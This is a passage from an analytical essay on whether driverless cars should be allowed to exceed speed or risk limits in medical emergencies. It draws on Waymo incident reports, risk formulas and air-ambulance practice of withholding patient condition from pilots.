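The cube rule may understate the risk from a single fast car, because it applies to the average speed of traffic. *Investigating speed-safety association* cites research on individual vehicles in which the rate of severe crashes rose exponentially with speed. If driving at 60 mph multiplied the risk by 100, speeding would be indefensible for a broken arm but would still pass the test for a heart attack as long as q was above about 2%.

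### Faster help at the legal speed

So far we have compared speeding with driving all the way to hospital at 40 mph. There may be a better lawful option, and Δs should measure the gain from speeding over the best one.

In a cardiac arrest, the best option may be to stop the car rather than speed to hospital. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review, explains that irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes without blood flow if nobody starts CPR. The trip takes six minutes even at 60 mph, and a passenger travelling alone has nobody to give her CPR. In the Dutch study, bystanders or first responders started CPR before the ambulance came in 84% of cases, and a portable automatic defibrillator gave the first shock in 62%. If the car could stop within two minutes beside somebody with a defibrillator, the woman would get a shock at least four minutes sooner than at the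 hospital. Based on the figures of Stieglis and colleagues, driving on would reduce a 50% chance of survival to about 39%.

In a heart attack, the car could go to meet an ambulance. According to the insurer Progressive, ambulances in American urban areas arrive an average of seven minutes after the call, which is a minute longer than the drive to hospital at 60 mph. If the ambulance starts from the hospital and both vehicles drive towards each other at 40 mph, they meet after four and a half minutes. The car keeps driving while the crew gets ready, so if they set off in less than three minutes, the patient still gets a defibrillator and trained help sooner than she would by speeding to the hospital. However, stopping to transfer her may delay the treatment of her artery. This option isn't available on a remote road with the nearest ambulance half an hour away.

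A phone call may also save time. In the German hospitals, the median wait for the X-ray fell from 73 minutes in 2012 to 46 in 2023, while journey times hardly changed. If a call ahead means the team is ready when the patient arrives, it could easily save more than three minutes. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) describes a driver who developed severe chest pain between Atlanta and Birmingham, Alabama, and phoned his son. The car was using the company's supervised self-driving software, and the son remotely changed its destination to the nearest hospital and alerted the staff. According to the company, doctors said the rerouting had probably helped save the man's life.

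### Letting the threshold change

Speed is still the best option available in some cases, such as a heart attack on that remote road. The simplest fix is an emergency mode with a second, higher threshold that applies once the mode is triggered. Inventors have proposed several versions. A patent application on uspto.report describes a method that determines whether a condition is life-threatening and can have the car drive itself to a hospital or to meet an ambulance. A patent examination record on Prosecution Insights discusses a design in which a medical facility can instruct a driverless car to exceed the speed limit.

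An emergency mode with one threshold has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a limit that suits a heart attack is about 700 times too lax for a broken arm. It therefore matters who can trigger the mode. Passengers could do it with a button, but they may be wrong or lying. If a hospital has to send the instruction, the decision is made by a doctor who cannot see the road.

A developer could instead write a table with a separate threshold or rule for each situation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a framework that adds layers of exceptions to a basic rule. For instance, the car must not cross a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. The software can then record whether a breach was justified. But an exception may depend on the wrong fact. The road rules that *Logical English,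 Prolog, and Multi-agent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) translates into code let an ambulance, but not an ordinary car, pass a red light. Because this exception depends on the type of vehicle, a car with a dying passenger has to wait. One expert in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted a different exception, to let a car match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the posted limit would be riskier.

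In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 driving rules, which can be ranked in more than 10³⁵ ways. They therefore sorted the rules into seven groups and let users reorder the groups for each situation. For an ambulance on duty, making progress could rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. They tested this on 92 traffic scenarios in which people had said which of two paths they preferred. A single order of priorities matched the majority's choice about 81% of the time, while orders tuned to each scenario matched it 85% to 86% of the time. Individuals typically agree with the majority only about 84% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

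The gain suggests that context matters, but the researchers tuned each order to people's preferences in that same scenario, which probably inflates the result. They also had to leave out progress because of limitations in the data, so the experiment cannot show whether people want a car to hurry for a sick passenger.

A table shifts the judgement to whoever writes it. Manas and colleagues ask how anyone could guarantee that a car will cope when several obscure rules interact in a rare situation, since there are soon too many combinations to check. For example, the table won't have a row for a passenger having an asthma attack while the car is behind a stopped school bus on an icy road.

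The most flexible repair replaces the list with the car's own estimates of q and Δs, made during the trip, and sets the limit at q × Δs. If the car overestimates Δs tenfold, it will accept ten times as much risk as it should. Estimates can also change abruptly. Burton and colleagues describe image software that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person would notice no difference between them. If a car's estimate of q changed that much, its limit would fall by more than two-thirds from one moment to the next.

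A limit that is raised for high stakes can also become too high to protect anyone. In a simulation in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), a car approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and hitting the pedestrian carried a penalty of 8. With the risk threshold at 0.1, 1 or 5, the car stopped, though closer to the crossing as the threshold rose. At 10, it hit the pedestrian, because the threshold exceeded the penalty for the collision. A developer who raised the limit several thousandfold for emergencies would therefore also need an absolute cap, which would be another fixed threshold.

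A person could supply the estimate. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical driverless army vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers the commander three routes. The commander picks one that is neither the fastest nor the best hidden, and orders the vehicle to report back if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overall aim was to save the soldier's life, stay under cover and avoid delay. The commander approves the decision partway through the detour.

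Here the commander judges the stakes for one patient on one day, which no developer could have done. But once the radio failed, the vehicle had to determine which part of its orders mattered most, using a method somebody must have chosen beforehand.

### The gap between intention and specification

A designer who wants a car to take more risk when a life depends on it has to turn that intention into something software can carry out, which is harder than stating it in English. Burton and colleagues call this problem the semantic gap and trace it to three causes. The system's environment is too varied and changeable to describe completely, the system itself is complex and hard to predict, and it takes over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and ethical judgement. With machine learning, designers no longer have to write the behaviour down, but they still have to show that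 the system has learned what they meant.

Their medical example is AI Clinician, a program that advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The intention is to cure the patient, but the specification is only to assign the patient to one of 750 states based on 48 recorded variables, and to recommend doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs that should lead to a better-scoring state. The program ignores the patient's history and uses only the electronic record. Some fluid losses are never recorded, so it might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor could see already had too much. A car that estimated Δs would have the same weakness, and probably far fewer measurements.

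Engineers currently narrow the gap mainly by reducing what the system has to do. For example, they confine driverless cars to mapped areas or have them stop at the roadside when a situation is unclear. Burton and colleagues note that these measures restrict the system's intended function. A fixed speed limit is a similar restriction, because the designer gives up faster driving in an emergency for a rule that is easy to specify.

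Some guidance leaves room for more risk. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for Britain's defence research laboratory to help engineers build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Their advice on risk criteria includes the point that autonomous systems in novel situations may involve trade-offs such as "temporary increases in risk but a longer-term benefit". Six minutes at 60 mph to save a patient's life would fit that description. But they give no rule for how large the increase may be or how certain the benefit must be, so an engineer who relied on this point would still need evidence for Δp, q and Δs.

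### The case for a fixed limit

A husband who speeds to hospital makes one decision about one trip. A developer who adds an emergency mode installs it in every car, and it is there on every trip, nearly all of which involve nobody who is ill. Let f be the share of trips on which the mode comes on. Let ε (epsilon) be the extra chance of a death that the mode adds to an average trip by existing at all, for instance through software faults or tampering. The mode saves lives overall only if

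ε < f × (q × Δs − Δp).

Suppose the mode comes on once in 100,000 trips (an invented figure), and half of those trips involve a real heart attack. With the earlier estimates, ε must then be below about one in 280 million. The risk of a fatal crash on the nine-minute trip was one in 6.7 million. If the mode made ordinary trips 3% more dangerous, it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

An increase of that size is quite possible. Bloomfield and colleagues list "Controls introduce new failures" among the reasons to doubt an analysis of a system's hazards. They also explain that engineers commonly protect a complicated system by adding a much simpler monitor, which they can trust to step in when danger is near. A monitor needs only a map and a speed reading to enforce a 40 mph limit. If the limit rose in an emergency, the monitor would have to rely on the software that diagnoses the passenger,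 which is the sort of component that monitors are added to guard against.

Exceptions also make a car harder to predict. A cyclist waiting to cross judges the gap assuming that cars are doing about 40. The preferences that Chang and colleagues used offer modest evidence that people value predictability. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car, and most people wanted it to hold its course rather than swerve to give them more room.

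*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds an argument about what society will tolerate. If a car rolled through stop signs whenever its software judged the junction to be clear, people would probably still see an unreasonable risk, because the developer would have automated breaking the law. The argument is less persuasive when someone is having a heart attack, since the car at the stop sign breaks the law only to save time. The paper's other example, a technology that halves road deaths overall but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, is harder to answer. An emergency mode could likewise pass the test for expected deaths while moving risk from patients to cyclists.

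Fixed responses can also harm people. Stopping is the usual safe fallback, but *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes a driverless car that stopped in the road in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

The fixed limit is right if ambulances or defibrillators usually reach patients sooner than a speeding car could reach a hospital. Δs is then close to zero or negative, and no emergency mode could be reliable enough to be justified. The fixed limit is also right if engineers cannot keep the mode from affecting ordinary trips. The exception is right only if speeding is the patient's best chance on enough trips and the mode does not affect the others. A developer could make the exception more likely to be right by enabling the mode only on quiet roads far from an ambulance station.

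The answer may also change as the cars improve. With cars a thousand times safer than human drivers, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind, the risk of a fatal crash on the nine-minute trip would be one in 6.7 billion. If the invented heart attack figures were right, and speeding was those patients' best option, then keeping to 40 mph would kill over 20 times as many people as crashes did.

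## What happens when an emergency meets a robotaxi?

Passengers have fallen ill, given birth and slept through their stops in driverless taxis. Most of the public record concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It includes emergencies inside the cars and cases where the cars got in the way of emergencies outside. Less of it bears on risk thresholds than the headlines suggest, because a car that stands still in front of an ambulance may be following a limit on risk, but it may also have misread the scene or be waiting for an employee to answer a question.

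### Help for a sick passenger

A Waymo passenger who feels ill can call 911 or reach the company's support staff through a tablet in the car. A Zoox passenger presses an emergency call button, and a representative contacts the emergency services. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* describes both arrangements. Waymo passengers can also tell the car to pull over or change destination, or ask a support agent to do it for them, although the Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported that agents cannot change the car's route.

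Remote assistants work behind the support staff and advise the vehicles. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written on behalf of a company that runs driverless trucks, describes the usual arrangement. The assistants can only give information or advice, and the truck acts on it only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck should still be able to pull off the road.

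Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar system. About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They do not watch the cars continuously. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an assistant, who usually answers within seconds. The car can reject the answer. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and passengers in difficulty. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Tesla's assistants have more control, according to its reply. They can change a car's destination and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 mph.

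An employee at any of these companies could therefore hear about a heart attack and get help, but could not make the car drive faster. Waymo told Markey that its cars were "strictly adhering to posted speed limits", and none of the three companies' letters describes an exception for a sick passenger. The limits on what employees can do may be less firm in practice. Markey's office found that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but said a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo cast doubt on this.

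The closest public case to that of the woman with chest pain involved a woman in labour, who was riding in a Waymo to a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco, on 8 December 2025. According to 6abc's *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (2025), support staff noticed "unusual activity" in the car, called her and then called 911 while the car kept driving. She gave birth on the way. Fortune (2025) reported that the car reached the hospital before emergency services reached the car, and a hospital spokesperson confirmed that mother and child had arrived.

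Continuing to the hospital at the legal speed seems to have been a good choice. If the staff had made the car pull over and wait for paramedics, the passenger would probably have waited longer for medical help. But she had chosen the hospital before she got in, so nobody had to work out where to take her, and no report covers whether a faster drive would have helped. One birth that went well is also weak evidence that the same choice would be right for a heart attack.

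### Sleeping passengers

Much more often, the passenger says nothing. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles on the way home from a party. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers and finally called 911. He woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

Emergency crews in Austin call these passengers "sleepers". Roger Patterson, a commander in the city's ambulance service, told the Los Angeles Times that the city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there. If the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

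That 3% can serve as an estimate of q, the chance that an emergency is real, in the earlier test of whether speeding prevents more deaths than it causes. If every real case in Austin had been a heart attack, the highest acceptable added risk would be 3% of the one-in-1,400 gain from arriving three minutes sooner, or about one in 47,000. Driving at 60 mph instead of 40 added a risk of only about one in 2.8 million, so speeding would pass the test easily even though 97% of the alarms were false.

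This result is unreliable for several reasons. Three per cent of 99 is about three people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 9%. If driving at 60 mph were 100 times as dangerous as driving at 40, speeding would pass only if q were above about 2%, and we can't tell from Austin's figures whether it is. Ambulance crews also take people to hospital for conditions in which three minutes hardly matter.

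False alarms do more to weaken the case for building an emergency mode, because having the mode could add risk to every trip. If half the alarms are real and one trip in 100,000 triggers the mode, it could make ordinary trips a little over 2% more dangerous before it killed more people than it saved. If only 3% are real, that limit falls to about 0.14%. More frequent alarms would raise the limit. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, when Waymo gave about 15 million trips across all its cities, so alarms there are probably more common than one in 60,000 trips. But even at one in 20,000, the limit would be only 0.7% if 3% of alarms were real.

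Speeding is the wrong response to a silent passenger, who may only be asleep. If his heart has stopped, the car should stop where somebody can reach him with a defibrillator. The more important threshold is how long an assistant should wait before calling 911. If Kasendar's heart had stopped when the car did, the firefighters would have come far too late, and driving faster could not have made up for the delay. But if assistants call at once, they send more crews to people who are only drunk or tired, and Patterson told the city council that the calls were already "very resource-heavy". A sensor that could reliably detect breathing would help with both problems.

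A passenger who asks for help, by contrast, is conscious, so her heart is beating, and she may well be better off in a moving car than a parked one. She can describe the pain, answer a nurse's questions and say whether she wants to go to hospital. The 3% does not apply to her, because it comes from people who had not asked for help and did not wake when someone else tried to rouse them. Her emergency is presumably much more likely to be real, but the companies do not publish figures on emergencies during rides.

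She could also be lying, which a sleeper cannot do. A false claim gains a passenger very little at present, but if it made the car go faster, people who were late would have a reason to lie, and every false claim would lower q for everyone else. An operator who estimated q before introducing an emergency mode would therefore probably set the threshold too high. If the car went faster only towards a hospital, much of the temptation would disappear. The operator could also review each claim afterwards, as courts and aviation regulators do, and charge people who had lied. But chest pain is easy to misjudge, so a heavy penalty might deter somebody with real chest pain who was afraid of being wrong.

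### Attacks on occupied cars

The clearest evidence about thresholds comes from an attack rather than a medical emergency. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco stopped in front of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that the company told them it would not direct the car away while somebody was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man, he moved away and the car left.

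In May, two men attacked a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at a junction in the same city. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), the car stayed where it was after one of them grabbed the bumper, and support staff declined Watson's request to move it while the men smashed its windows. Watson was in the front passenger seat when the windscreen shattered. The attack lasted about 10 minutes, and *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) adds that he could not sound the horn. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had thought he would die.

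A risk limit kept both cars in place. In each case, the software had detected people in front of the car, and the passengers reached the support staff. The staff knew what was happening but had no discretion to move the car, because the company does not move a car when somebody is that close.

Griffith writes that a taxi driver would have driven away. The usual argument for protecting bystanders is weaker here because the man at the bumper created all of the danger, unlike the cyclist on the road to the hospital, who did nothing to create it. For that reason, the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues would give the man's risk somewhat less weight, though never zero. Waymo's rule, as its staff explained it to Fulop, gives him the same protection as a child who has wandered into the road. Because the rule is predictable, anyone can use it to hold a car in place.

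Still, the limit is defensible, because a car that pushed past people at its bumper could kill somebody, and it might mistake a confused or drunk pedestrian for an attacker. None of the passengers Griffith describes was seriously hurt. One of them, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, sat in a Waymo in Los Angeles for about five minutes while five men on e-bikes banged on the windows. He said he felt safe, and that a human driver might have panicked, made things worse or forced him to hand over his wallet.

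Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, is less comfortable with the arrangement. In Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, he argued that a human driver steers the car but is also "the captain of the ship", and that nobody takes over the captain's role when a computer drives. He doubted that a call centre employee could grasp such a situation quickly enough to help.

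So far the rule has mostly led to frightened passengers and damaged cars, and it has protected attackers from injury. On that record, it may well have prevented more harm than it caused. But the record is short, and it depends on the windows not breaking. Fulop thought the man would have got in if he had kept hitting the same window.

### A blackout and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped all over the city. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymos delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters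 on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Occasionally, though, a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

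Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

Before Waymo published its explanation, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the wireless network might have gone down. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice as unsafe, which would have been evidence about a risk limit. But Waymo's account best fits another of his suspicions, that the industry had poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many come in. One assistant for every 43 cars can be enough if the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once.

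The main cause was therefore a shortage of remote staff, but Waymo's threshold for how unsure a car should be before asking for confirmation contributed to that shortage. Waymo said it chose this rule "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars. The rule made each junction a little safer, but with a larger fleet in a blackout, it helped delay an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Waymo then announced that it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is a modest example of an operator making a car's caution depend on context. Doing the same for a heart attack would be much harder, because a power cut affects thousands of junctions, the utility can confirm it, and a car that treats a dark junction as a four-way stop is obeying the law.

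### Blocked ambulances and misread scenes

The case in which a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin is harder to classify. A gunman killed three people there on 1 March 2026, and 15 others were injured. About eight minutes after the first 911 call, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger stopped sideways across a street in the middle of a U-turn. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact the company, climbed in and drove it into a car park. The episode took under three minutes. The ambulance had found another route, and the ambulance service told Axios, in *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), that the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

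Axios described the car as stuck between two things it was trying to do at once. That could mean that the planner rated every way of finishing the turn as too risky, or that it failed to interpret a street full of sirens and running people. Waymo's account to officials is confidential, so the public cannot tell which. The car's behavior at the shooting is therefore at most weak evidence that a threshold was too strict.

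A few minutes later, four or five Waymos stood at the junction with ambulances backing up behind them, although firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances. Police and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes while the traffic lights went through several cycles. The cars moved only after somebody contacted remote assistance, according to The Austin Chronicle. A police lieutenant told the city council that the cars had struggled since 2023 to follow people directing traffic, and that they obeyed signals more than officers. The cars mainly failed to interpret the scene, and allowing them to take more risk would not make them respond to a wave they could not interpret. Waymo had also excluded its cars from a much smaller area than the 1,000-foot radius the city expected.

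Other incidents involve the same weakness. In October 2025 a Waymo drove into a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Waymos there also illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times that autumn, once just after a child had crossed in front of the car. Those cars took too much risk, so a higher threshold for acceptable risk would hardly have helped.

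The cause of some incidents remains unknown. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* describes a Waymo with a passenger inside that got stuck among stopped cars near a fire outside Redwood City, California. Remote assistants tried to free it and failed, and Waymo asked the police to drive it away. The car might have rejected the assistants' advice or found no way through, but a staff shortage was not the problem, since assistants were available.

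On 4 July 2026 Waymos stopped in San Francisco's streets as crowds left the fireworks. The mayor wrote that they had "struggled to navigate growing volumes of vehicular traffic and pedestrians". The cause may have been the freezing robot problem or another backlog of requests. Barmann quotes a statement in which Waymo lists other big events it had served but does not explain the stoppages.

Four days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency", rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases", and said it would meet developers by the end of the month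 to hear their solutions.

The regulator mostly complained about detection and response, and did not ask for cars that would take more risk when a life was at stake. But its point about edge cases also applies to emergencies inside the car. A family may have to rush someone to hospital once in a lifetime, but a company that gives 400,000 trips a week can expect sick passengers regularly and cannot plausibly say that it did not foresee them.

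Texas also responded to similar incidents. A 2025 law had already let the state's motor vehicle department authorise and suspend commercial driverless services. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new rules will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight. A good plan could shorten hotline waits or get cars out of a closed street, but it would not by itself change what a car does for its passenger.

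### Crash statistics and the rare case

Waymo still has an impressive safety record. In February 2026 it told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Griffith also mentions a 2023 study in which self-driving cars had rear-end collisions twice as often as human drivers. Waymo disputed that finding with its own data. For a healthy passenger on an ordinary trip, this lower rate of serious crashes is a strong reason to prefer the robotaxi.

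It counts crashes, so it provides almost no information about what happens to the woman with chest pain. If she dies of a heart attack while the car keeps to 40 mph, the trip counts in the statistics as nine minutes without a crash. A trip also counts as crash-free if the car stops in front of an ambulance, whatever happens to the patient.

Adding those deaths to the total would barely change it. Waymo had given about 20 million trips by February 2026. Suppose that on one in 100,000 of them, or 200 trips, the passenger was really having a heart attack and speeding would have been the best option. If keeping to the limit lowers each of those passengers' chance of survival by one in 1,400, it would have caused 0.14 expected deaths. Human drivers, at one fatal accident per million hours, would have had about three fatal crashes over 20 million nine-minute trips. Waymo would need to give about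 140 million trips, seven times its total, before the limit could be expected to cause one death, and nobody could distinguish that death from the heart attack deaths that speeding would not have prevented.

Harm that small is a fair reason to keep the limit unchanged, at least until the fleet is much larger. But that argument depends on the estimates for medical trips, not the 90% figure, which compares robotaxis with human drivers. A developer considering an emergency mode has to compare two versions of the same robotaxi. If the mode came on once in 100,000 trips and didn't affect the others, both versions would have almost the same crash rate. Comparing them would require records of how each sick passenger raised the alarm, how long help took to arrive and what the doctors found.

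## Is human judgement in a medical emergency a good model to copy?

After decades of experience, many American air ambulance operators concluded that pilots should not know how ill the patient is. The usual argument for letting a car speed to hospital assumes instead that a husband in a similar position, who sees that his wife is ill, would be right to drive faster.

### Why pilots may not know who the patient is

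The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, examined 59 accidents involving medical helicopters between 1978 and 1986. According to a later summary (NTSB, 2016), crashes of medical helicopters were 3.5 times as likely to be fatal as those of other helicopters, and the most common factor was reduced visibility.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988) to hospital flight programmes reports that many pilots told investigators they had felt pressure, "ranging from mild to extreme", to complete flights they thought unsafe. The pilots worked most closely with the medical staff, because hospitals usually leased a helicopter and its pilots from a company whose managers might be in a distant city. If one operator declined a patient because of the weather, the hospital might call another. A second NTSB *Safety Recommendation* (1988), addressed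 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), adds that pilots in a hurry sometimes left without a full weather briefing. The NTSB wanted hospitals and operators to keep decisions about flying separate from medical decisions.

Pilots described the same problem in confidential reports to NASA. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Incident Reports Highlight Hazards in EMS Helicopter Operations* (1995) presents Linda Connell and William Reynard's analysis of 68 of these reports. The patient's condition was the most common source of time pressure, at 44%. One captain, carrying a woman in high-risk labour, became trapped above the clouds and had to descend through them in a helicopter that was not certified for it. In another report, a pilot wrote, "I allowed the patient's condition to influence my decision." The reports were voluntary, so the 44% cannot show how often pilots in general feel this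 pressure.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2006) drew on an investigation of 55 air ambulance accidents, which killed 54 people in three years. In Nevada in 2004, a pilot carrying an infant at night flew directly over dark, mountainous country. A slightly longer route along a motorway would have avoided the highest ground. The helicopter crashed, killing the infant, the mother and all three crew. The investigators thought the patient's age might have put extra pressure on the pilot. In Utah the year before, one pilot turned back because of the weather and warned the next, who flew anyway and died with a paramedic when the helicopter crashed.

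The NTSB judged that 13 of the 55 accidents might not have happened if the operators had formally evaluated the risk of each flight. It wanted the pilot, and possibly a second person, to do this without the sense of urgency that comes with the first call.

The accidents are weaker evidence about the effect of knowing the patient's condition. In 35 of the 55, the aircraft carried medical staff but no patient. Some of those crews were on their way to collect a patient and may have felt the same urgency, but crews returning to base had no patient to help. Flights without a patient also had looser rules on weather and rest. The investigators could show that pilots had accepted bad risks, but rarely that they did so out of concern for a patient.

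### A threshold that leaves the patient out

Federal law now requires a risk analysis before an air ambulance helicopter takes off. The rule, 14 CFR 135.617, appears with the FAA's *Operations control centers* (2025).

1. The operator writes a worksheet, using a method that the FAA has approved. It must cover the terrain, landing site and fuel, the crew's fatigue and stress, the weather, and whether another operator has refused the flight.
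2. The operator decides in advance how much risk a pilot may accept without asking a manager.
3. Before the first leg of the trip, the pilot completes and signs the worksheet and looks for ways to reduce the risk.
4. If the risk exceeds the operator's level, a manager has to approve the flight.
5. If the operator has ten or more of these helicopters, a specialist in a control centre checks the worksheet and confirms in writing that the flight can go safely.

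The FAA's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Operations* (2015) includes a sample scoring system that rates each hazard's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then sorts the combinations into green, yellow and red. A green flight can leave. A yellow flight needs a decision from somebody with authority over operations, who might ask for a lighter load or a lower landing site. A red flight should not leave until the crew has found a way to reduce the risk. The FAA lets each operator choose its own factors and numbers, so two companies could score the same flight differently.

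The rule does not list the patient's condition as a factor. In non-binding guidance, the FAA goes further and advises against telling the pilot about it before the pilot decides whether to fly. The agency dropped the word "emergency" from its name for these services, and it discourages operators from calling a flight a "mission", because the military idea of a mission allows for "acceptable losses". EMRA, an association of trainee emergency doctors, uses the term "blinding" for withholding the nature of the call and says that many services do it. The medical reference work StatPearls describes blinding as accepted best practice, along with a rule that any crew member can cancel a flight without giving a reason.

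People fix this risk threshold in advance to keep the emergency out of the decision. The threshold still depends on other circumstances. For example, a pilot who has passed a test on the local terrain within the past year may fly there in worse weather than elsewhere. If the patient deteriorates during the flight and the crew has to divert, the FAA says the crew should reconsider the risk. In terms of the earlier condition for speeding, Δp < q × Δs, the worksheet estimates the added danger, Δp, in some detail and deliberately leaves out what the patient stands to gain, q × Δs.

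Ignoring the patient's condition can mean turning down flights that are worth the risk. Jetwhine (2009), an aviation blog, interviewed a flight nurse whose service did not consider the patient's condition when deciding whether to fly. The service had carried 498 patients the previous year and had not launched for about 300 others, mostly because of the weather. Some of those 300 might have gained enough from a flight to justify the extra danger, but the blog doesn't report what happened to them.

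A fixed risk limit would probably do more harm in a robotaxi than in a medical helicopter. Nearly everyone who needs a medical helicopter is seriously ill, while a robotaxi carries both shoppers and people having heart attacks, so its limit has to cover a much wider range of needs. Many patients who cannot fly can also go by road ambulance instead. And a helicopter crash often kills the patient as well as the crew, so even somebody who cared only about the patient would want a cautious pilot.

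### Has it made flying safer?

Fatal crashes fell sharply after 2008, when nine crashes killed 29 people. The next nine fatal crashes were spread over more than four years, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2013). Industry representatives credited a range of safety measures that operators had adopted voluntarily, so nobody can tell how much blinding contributed. Some of the improvement was also likely due to chance, because 2008 was the worst year on record.

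Bad decisions still occur. Baumgartner, Durham and colleagues (2024), in *Human Factors Analysis of Helicopter Air Ambulance Accidents, Incidents, and Events (2013-2023)*, identified errors of judgement in 22 of 53 accidents. In one, the pilot took off in cloud and darkness although the patient could have gone by road. Investigators blamed the pilot's fixation on completing the mission, which they inferred partly from text messages to a friend. Not telling pilots about the patient's condition removes one source of pressure, but Baumgartner and colleagues point out that pilots also worry about their company's finances and its demands for a quick take-off.

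A fatal helicopter flight in Ohio in January 2019 shows how an operator can undermine the risk analysis its pilots are supposed to complete. Two other operators had declined the flight because of the weather. Survival Flight's pilot on duty accepted it after about 28 seconds, and the pilot on the next shift walked straight to the running helicopter and left. Neither had completed the risk analysis, and the first pilot expected the second to do it after the flight. The second pilot flew into snow and hit trees while apparently trying to turn around. She, a nurse and a paramedic were killed. The NTSB blamed the company, which pressed its pilots to complete flights and punished them for some safety decisions. Its risk worksheet also left out refusals by other operators and the weather forecast along the route. When investigators scored the flight on a worksheet that included everything the FAA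 recommends, its risk came out two levels higher.

A driverless car would do better than Survival Flight in one respect, since its developer can make the software check the risk before every manoeuvre. But the check could still have the same flaw as the worksheet, because the software will miss any risk its developer left out.

### What lights and sirens gain

Road ambulance crews do know how ill the patient is, and they can choose whether to hurry. Hunt, Brown and colleagues (1995), in *Is Ambulance Transport Time With Lights and Siren Faster Than That Without?*, timed 50 trips to hospital with lights and siren in Greenville, North Carolina, then timed the same routes without them. The trips with lights and siren were 43.5 seconds faster on average.

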